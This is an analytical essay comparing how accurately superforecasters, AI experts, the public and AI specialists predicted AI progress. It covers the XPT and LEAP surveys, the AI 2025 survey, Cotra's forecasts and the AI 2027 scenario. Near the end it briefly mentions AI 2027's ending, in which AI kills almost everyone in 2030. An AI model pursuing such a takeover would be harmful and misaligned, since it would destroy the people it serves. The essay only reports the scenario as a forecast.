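Nearly all of this comes from the first result, which favours the experts by 2.6 to 1. After seeing it, both groups would conclude that a surge was probably under way. The experts would then give the second result a 76% probability and the superforecasters 66%, so it multiplies the ratio by only 1.15. The third and fourth results barely change it.

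The real questions were less closely linked than those in the model. The Olympiad result came later than the benchmark scores and required written proofs, so a forecaster could have expected rapid progress on multiple-choice exams and still doubted that AI would win gold by 2025. The right ratio is between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably much nearer to 3 to 1. FRI's choice of results may also matter, because the 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, and a ratio based only on the biggest surprises would exaggerate the experts' lead.

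Odds of a few to one are still a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks, but they are not enough to show that superforecasters are generally worse at forecasting AI. The superforecasters might have looked better if progress had been slow over the period.

### Equal accuracy across all 38 questions

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. FRI treated experts answering outside their fields and specialists in existential risk generally as two further groups. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores, which is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles if the scores follow a bell curve.

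The difference between the superforecasters and the experts was not statistically significant. With only 38 questions, several of them closely related, that alone does not rule out a moderate difference. But the measured gap was also small, and the overall result does not suggest that either group did much better than the other.

The groups could be equal overall despite being so far apart on AI because the four AI results make up only about a tenth of the questions. If we treat each of the four as a yes-or-no question that resolved as yes, the superforecasters' average Brier score on them would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, which leaves the superforecasters behind by 0.94 in total. To match the experts overall, they would need to do better by only 0.028 on each of the other 34 questions. They could do this by giving 2% to events that don't happen while the experts give them 17%.

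The log score penalizes the superforecasters' low probabilities more heavily, but they could still make up the difference on the other 34 questions. If they gave the right answer about 90% on each of those and the experts gave it 80%, the totals would be almost equal. FRI did not calculate its result this way, but the example shows that small leads on many questions can offset a large deficit on a few when scores are averaged.

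On the other questions, superforecasters had many chances to catch up with the experts. Many of these questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so low probabilities scored well. Both groups also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and the experts' medians were further off. Someone who generally expects less change than others will tend to do better on questions like these and worse on AI benchmarks.

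The overall tie therefore depends on the mix of questions. The experts might have come out ahead if the set had included twice as many AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters might have if it had included none. The overall score covers more questions, but most of them are not about AI. The four AI results are more relevant to deciding whose AI forecasts to trust, but there are too few of them to be sure.

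### Comparison with the public

Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the educated members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

A gap of that size is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that the superforecasters' advantage over the public carries over to this broader mix of subjects. But their forecasting skill can't be the only reason, because experts whom FRI chose for their knowledge were ahead of the public by about as much. Both groups spent months in discussion, put in dozens of hours of work and were interested enough to volunteer. To isolate the effect of superforecasting skill, FRI would have needed a group of ordinary people who put in the same effort.

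### Comparison with mechanical forecasts

Individual participants failed to beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. FRI attributes this partly to the kinds of questions that had resolved. When most of the unlikely events don't happen and most quantities change slowly, it is hard to do better than predicting that things will go on as before.

This result is awkward for both groups, but perhaps more so for the superforecasters, because the Good Judgment Project had taught its forecasters to look up base rates and extrapolate trends. Anyone could have matched the rules by applying them. Participants' departures from the rules must have made their forecasts less accurate on average.

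The result doesn't show how the rules performed on AI questions alone, where they would have given very different answers. A no-change forecast for MATH made just after Minerva would have been 19 points too low a year later, and the same rule would have ruled out an Olympiad gold. The no-change rule's good overall score must therefore have come mostly from other subjects.

A forecast based on extrapolating the trend would have depended heavily on when it was made. The MATH record rose by about 43 points in the year to the end of June 2022, and a straight line at that rate would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. A few weeks earlier, before Google published Minerva's result, the record had hardly moved for a year, so the same method would have predicted almost no progress. Forecasters had to judge for themselves whether Minerva was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress.

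On the AI questions, the superforecasters expected progress, and more of it in the final round than in the first, but they still underestimated it. This differs from the mistake participants made on the slow-moving questions, where a forecast of no change would often have been more accurate.

### What pooling the forecasts added

Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the two groups. When FRI took the median forecast on each question, accuracy improved by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual participants, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

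Taking the median forecast reduces error when some forecasts are too high and others are too low. Suppose five forecasters expect a benchmark score of 30, 45, 60, 70 and 95. If the result is 60, their average error is 18 points, but the median is exactly right. If the result is 95, their average error is 35 points, and the median is also off by 35. The median is no better in the second case because no forecast was too high.

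On AI progress, the experts' typical forecasts were too low and the superforecasters' were lower, so a median of everyone's forecasts would still have been too low. The overall gain from pooling is therefore limited evidence about AI forecasts. FRI also pooled forecasts from all kinds of participants, so we can't credit the improvement to superforecasters alone.

Still, the pooled forecast is the fairer one to compare with a mechanical rule, because the geopolitical tournament judged teams of researchers on their combined forecasts and anyone using superforecasters would usually ask for a combined answer too. The XPT participants' pooled forecasts were somewhat better than the poor individual results suggest, but they did not improve on a trend line.

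### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts' figure may be unreliable because only five AI domain experts were left in the sample when FRI compared tournament answers on this question with a later survey.

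A yes would also be much stronger evidence than a no. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the question will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 26 independent questions like this one, all resolving as no, to balance a single yes. A few years without a yes would therefore do little to show that the superforecasters had been right to say 1%.

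Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed more recent forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026, and found that AI experts had again expected too little progress and superforecasters had expected even less.

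## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against outcomes

Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which FRI has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month since June 2025. The participants had seen far more of modern AI than those in the XPT, who finished a month before ChatGPT came out. They still underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. But the superforecasters mostly made forecasts close to the experts', and expected faster change than the experts did on a few questions.

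### Who takes part and how they answer

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one survey in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the second survey.

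The choice of experts matters because many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who answered had such ties, compared with 14% of those FRI invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group and found that the overall results hardly changed. The four types of expert also gave similar forecasts, so the medians don't depend much on the mix of experts.

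FRI pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. Despite being paid less, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 minutes for the median member of the public. If the superforecasters prove more accurate than the experts, their extra effort may be part of the reason.

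For questions about a quantity, participants give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Someone who answers 23%, 31% and 41% for a benchmark score thinks there is an even chance that the score will fall between 23% and 41%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 41%. FRI then takes the median of each number across the group. The resulting figures describe a typical member but leave out the disagreement between experts, which accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts.

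### Mathematics and programming benchmarks

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished math problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. In the summer of 2025, FRI asked participants to forecast the best score an AI system would achieve on the first three tiers of difficulty. The record it showed them was 19%.

| Deadline | Public's median | Experts' median | Experts' 75th percentile | Best score |
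|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 41% | 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters made similar forecasts to the experts. The 40.7% score for the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the score for September 2026 comes from Todd.

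The forecasts for 2025 were fairly good. The result was about ten points above the experts' median but just inside the typical expert's middle range. The longer-range forecasts were badly wrong. By September 2026, the record had passed a level that the typical expert thought had only about a one-in-four chance of being reached by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

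A straight-line trend would have done better. The record had climbed from about zero to 19% in just under a year. Continuing at 19 points a year would have brought it to about 32% at the end of 2025 and 70% at the end of 2027. The experts' median for 2025 was almost exactly on this line, but their median for 2027 was 15 points below it, so the typical expert expected progress to slow. Some wrote that the fastest gains were over, and others that AI companies would run short of good mathematical training data. Progress sped up instead, and even the straight line would have given only about 46% for September 2026. A no-change forecast of 19% would have been worse than any group's median.

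Forecasts of programming ability went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth survey wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025.

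The superforecasters did poorly here too. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast in all three groups, so the typical superforecaster must have expected less than half the score that AI systems had reached a year before that deadline. A quarter of the superforecasters did expect at least 60% by 2030.

The benchmark is less precise than these percentages make it look. According to a comment on FRI's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, and the best systems had each solved one when FRI asked the question. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% corresponds to eight. That is a large improvement, but each problem changes the score by nearly seven points.

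### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the system succeeds on about 80% of software tasks that take a human expert three hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of this measure from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This new record was already above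 the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

All three groups had expected the record to roughly double in eight months, and it did so within 18 days of the survey opening. The timing makes progress look more sudden than it was, because the record changes only when METR publishes results for a new model. But Todd, who had forecast six hours for the end of the year, thought in October that his forecast was on track. If he is right, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts will both have been about two and a half hours too low.

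FRI also asked when an AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts on every AI result in FRI's summary. Here they expected the milestone two years sooner than the experts did, although the two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost the same. The experts must have expected growth to slow more in later years than the superforecasters did, even though the Mythos record was less than two doublings short of eight hours.

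### Revenue and use at work

Superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate of sales) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July. Todd gives no median for the experts, so this doesn't show which group was more accurate. His own forecast was $225 billion for all the leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too high.

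Forecasters also appear to have underestimated the use of AI at work. The median expert expected workers to use generative AI for 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Superforecasters answered similarly, while the public expected only 10% in 2030. Todd gives the actual figure for the end of 2025 as 5.7%, within the typical expert's middle range, which went up to 6%.

The error may have come from the starting figure FRI gave the participants, a 2% share in late 2024, which was based on an early version of a study. The study's revised estimate was between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, AI use had already reached the forecast level a year before the deadline and then grew by about 40%. The forecasters, who had expected it to double, would then have overestimated its growth even though their forecast of its level was too low.

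### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another.

The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers for all three dates. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Answers varied widely within each group. A quarter of experts gave 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

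On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community behind Lean certified it as correct the next day. Todd had reported in October that AI had apparently solved another of the six, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September. That result still awaited formal validation when he wrote.

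Under FRI's rules, the question for 2027 resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Without such a report, the question resolves as no, even if the proof is correct. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

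The institute's rules make an early report unlikely. It recognises a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, noticed this and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, far above both groups' medians, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

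Even if the two years began on the day each solution came out, they would end in September 2028 for the Navier-Stokes result and November 2028 for the Riemann proof. The 2027 question will therefore resolve as no unless FRI accepts an earlier statement from the institute. The 2030 question could resolve either way, because the institute took about seven years to recognise the solution to the one problem solved before these, and a similar delay would last until late 2033.

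The same forecast can therefore look very good or very bad. The experts' 10% for 2027 earns a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolves as no, but 0.81 if we treat it as a forecast of whether AI would produce a correct proof by then. Many panelists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, so we can't tell how much of their doubt was about AI rather than the institute. The question is also poor evidence on whether superforecasting skill transfers, because superforecasters and experts gave almost the same answers.

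In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He doesn't name the source or quote the exact question. If it was about finding a solution and not official recognition, forecasters with excellent general records missed an event only months away, and researchers in the field had done no better.

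### When AI would match the superforecasters

FRI has also asked LEAP panelists when AI systems will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. The baseline comes from superforecasters who answered a set of the test's questions in 2024. In the fifth wave, which FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

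FRI described the superforecasters as the group most "bullish" about automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes this description, pointing out that many who expected an early win also argued that it would mean little. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific:

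- The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
- Many questions are about subjects such as weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does.
- FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the baseline by luck.
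- ForecastBench leaves out some of what superforecasters do in practice, such as working in teams, updating their forecasts and deciding which questions to ask.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Nine months later, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI.

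For Cassi's system, FRI calculated a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. All of these values are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and with the lower ones the superforecasters could easily have a real lead. FRI says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which would answer Good Judgment's first objection.

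The July results also weaken the objection about data-heavy questions. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these more often call for judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment had noted that superforecasters were well ahead on these questions, but by July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on them too.

However, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on these questions, so a system can do well by copying it. *The copier line* calculates that a forecaster who only copied the price would score 70.93 on the site's index. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher. Of 527 forecasters on the site, 442 did worse than copying the price would have. The superforecasters and Cassi's system both beat the price in a simple statistical test, but no forecaster clearly beat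 it after a correction for the number of comparisons. This supports Good Judgment's worry about luck, though the correction affects the superforecasters' lead over the market as much as Cassi's.

Evidence from Metaculus is mixed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he cautions that such tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of bots on Metaculus's own measures.

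July's result doesn't settle the LEAP question, because it showed only parity and the question requires AI systems to beat the baseline. But if they pull ahead soon, the superforecasters' date of 2028 will have been too late, and the experts' date will have been further off. The superforecasters may have done better here because the question was about forecasting, in which they were the domain experts.

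### Where superforecasters and experts differed

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on all the forecasts from the first three waves that bear clearly on the pace of AI progress. In 69% of them, the superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. This fits Todd's view that superforecasters generally expected slower progress than experts did. But the results so far provide little direct evidence that the experts were more accurate. The two groups gave similar forecasts on FrontierMath and AI use at work, and the superforecasters' forecast was slightly higher on METR's measure for the end of 2026.

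One of the larger early differences was about the general pace of progress. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Superforecasters expected 14% of panelists to choose it, on average, while experts expected 23% and the public 26%. FRI at first reported these answers as the probability of the scenario, which can be very different. Someone certain that 23% of a divided panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they thought there was no chance of most panelists choosing it. FRI revised its report after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The figures still suggest that superforecasters expected less progress than the other groups did.

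The superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In the first wave and again in the eighth, nine months later, FRI asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

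The best forecasters in the geopolitical tournament revised their forecasts more often than others, so this change may reflect the same skill. The superforecasters may also just have started too low and had further to move. Nobody will be able to score these answers, because FRI considers the question too subjective to resolve.

By the eighth wave, superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts did. FRI defined it as an affordable AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they would, the median superforecaster expected that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters had been more optimistic about AI-discovered medicines from the start. They expected these to make up 45% of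 sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

Forecasters who expected little change have also been right on some questions. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there had been none as of October 2026. A forecaster who assumed that higher benchmark scores would quickly transform the economy would have done badly on these questions. In the first LEAP wave, no group expected large job losses among manual or service workers by 2030. The median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that the recent trend implied.

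### Why early results exaggerate the underestimates

FRI's formal accuracy report covers the XPT. For LEAP, comparisons with outcomes come from Todd and from FRI's posts on individual waves, and many involve forecasts whose deadlines are still years away. Before a deadline, underestimates are easier to find than overestimates because a record benchmark score can rise but not fall. A forecast is too low once the record passes it, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline.

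Suppose a group makes 100 unbiased forecasts of record scores for the end of 2030, so that 50 of the final scores will be above its medians and 50 below. By late 2026, ten of the records might already have passed the medians. The only errors known by then would be ten underestimates. The same thing happens with forecasts of milestone dates, because milestones that arrive early resolve first.

We can avoid this problem by looking only at forecasts whose deadlines have passed, whichever way they turned out. Two of the forecasts above qualify, the ones for FrontierMath scores and AI use at work at the end of 2025. Both results were above the typical expert's median but below the 75th percentile. This suggests the forecasts were somewhat too low, but two such results could easily be luck.

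The bias can't explain all of the later results. Some records would pass even an unbiased group's medians early, but rarely by as much as on FrontierMath, where the September 2026 score was already above the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI systems reached the experts' 2030 median within weeks. Todd, who took part in the panel, also underestimated progress, but by less. Three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell within his stated ranges, and his other two forecasts were much too low. He thinks he gave too much weight to the chance that progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace. But the same new models improved at both mathematics and programming, so these misses, like those on the XPT's benchmark questions, are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

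Company leaders were too optimistic over this period, but they erred by less than most forecasters, who were too pessimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months. This comparison is looser than the others because the leaders' public statements rarely had exact deadlines or rules for deciding whether they had come true.

The LEAP questions that take longest to resolve tend to be about the physical world, where regulation, manufacturing and public acceptance can hold back a technology that already works. One of the biggest gaps between superforecasters and experts is on a question of this kind, about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles will provide. That share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 2% and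 8%. FRI will measure the share over a whole year, so the question can't resolve early, however fast the vehicles spread. A share below about 4.5% in 2027 would be closer to the superforecasters' median than to the experts'.

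## Forecasters who follow AI closely: the AI 2025 survey and the AI 2027 scenario

Some people with good forecasting records have spent years specialising in AI. If superforecasters go wrong on AI because they lack knowledge of it, these specialists should do better. We can now check two of their efforts. One is a survey from the end of 2024 about where AI would stand a year later. The other is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project released in April 2025.

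### Who answered the survey

Sage, which runs the website AI Digest, kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, whom the organisers reached through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five on benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Only a few had a known forecasting record, including Peter Wildeford, a regular top performer in forecasting contests, who finished 14th.

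### The benchmark forecasts

Apart from FrontierMath, the benchmarks test practical computer work. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. Partway through the survey, on about 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model whose reported scores were well above some of the old records.

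| Benchmark | Record at the time | Reported after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the actual result than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, whichever starting figure we use. Comparing the forecasts with past trends is harder because most of the benchmarks were only months old. OSWorld had the longest history, with a record of 12.2% in April 2024 that had doubled by the end of the year. Extending those two figures to the end of 2025 gives about 43% with a straight line and about 69% with a constant growth rate. The forecasters were more accurate than the straight line but less accurate than the constant growth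 rate. Even this comparison is imprecise, since OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two opposite errors happened to offset each other. People who answered before o3 was announced had a median about 30 points too low, which o3 passed within weeks. People who answered afterwards, about twice as many, had a median about 10 points too high. Part of the later group's error came from the starting figure of 24%, which was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, never measured more than 18.7% for o3. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows a crowd of 15 people on the site at 65.7% in February 2025, an even larger overestimate.

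Cybench was the largest miss, at 20 points. Epoch AI read the explanations left by a few dozen respondents and suggests two causes. Many had argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would bring scrutiny. This second group was reasoning about how companies behave, and people close to the industry might have expected to do that well.

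The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the outdated baseline could account for about half of the error.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that companies were training their models for this test, and others that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is past its midpoint. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is unsure why they led to the wrong answer. The starting figure may again be part of the reason, because o3 reached 71.7% with five attempts at each problem. The organisers didn't count that score, and the best single-attempt record that December was 62%.

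Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 127 and 149 people did so for each benchmark. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated people. The Hypermind crowd's 90% ranges had missed the result on two of four benchmarks. The typical specialist in this survey doesn't seem to have been overconfident about these benchmarks, but five related benchmarks in a single year can't establish calibration.

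### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The same people did much worse on AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. Eight Metaculus users made nearly the same error, forecasting $16.3 billion.

The baseline was again out of date. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. From the correct baseline, that growth would give about $22 billion, still well short of the actual result, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in the year.

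By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents follow AI closely and may have assumed that the public soon would too.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The organisers resolved all three questions as yes, although OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025 and the organisers had at first planned to leave the weapons question unresolved. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but these results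 don't suggest that their accuracy on benchmarks extended to predicting how companies or the public would respond.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. Cotra answered on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, and later reviewed the results in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, while the revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. The usual view is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

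Cotra's main forecast for 2026 appears to have been far too low, even though it was above the long-run trend. In January the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured was just under five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress seemed to have sped up recently. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra thought the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

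Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. It had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, and was far from being able to plan a wedding. But AI had proved so many new theorems that Cotra counted writing a publishable mathematics paper as beaten "in spirit".

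Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. This conclusion depends on how early the successes came and on Cotra's judgment of what counts as success. The number of successes alone doesn't support it, since the forecasts implied that about four easy tasks and one hard one would be achieved by December. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

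### AI 2027 as a most likely path

*AI 2027* was written mainly by Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a contributor to the new scenario writes that the old one could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Lifland is the forecaster with the strong general record who took part in the Hypermind contest.

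Lifland's forecasts for artificial general intelligence moved much earlier as he specialised. In 2021, his median year was 2060, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At the time, he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022, after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and to 2031 by April 2025.

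In the scenario, AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. The systems can do all the work of the best programmers by March 2027, and within about a year they far surpass people at every mental task. "AI 2027" has two endings, and in the one it presents as more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

They did not think all this had an even chance of happening by 2027. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland explained that 2027 was close to the *mode*, the single most likely year. The median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the remaining 50% to all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the chance by the end of 2027 is only 20%. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as roughly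 the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out.

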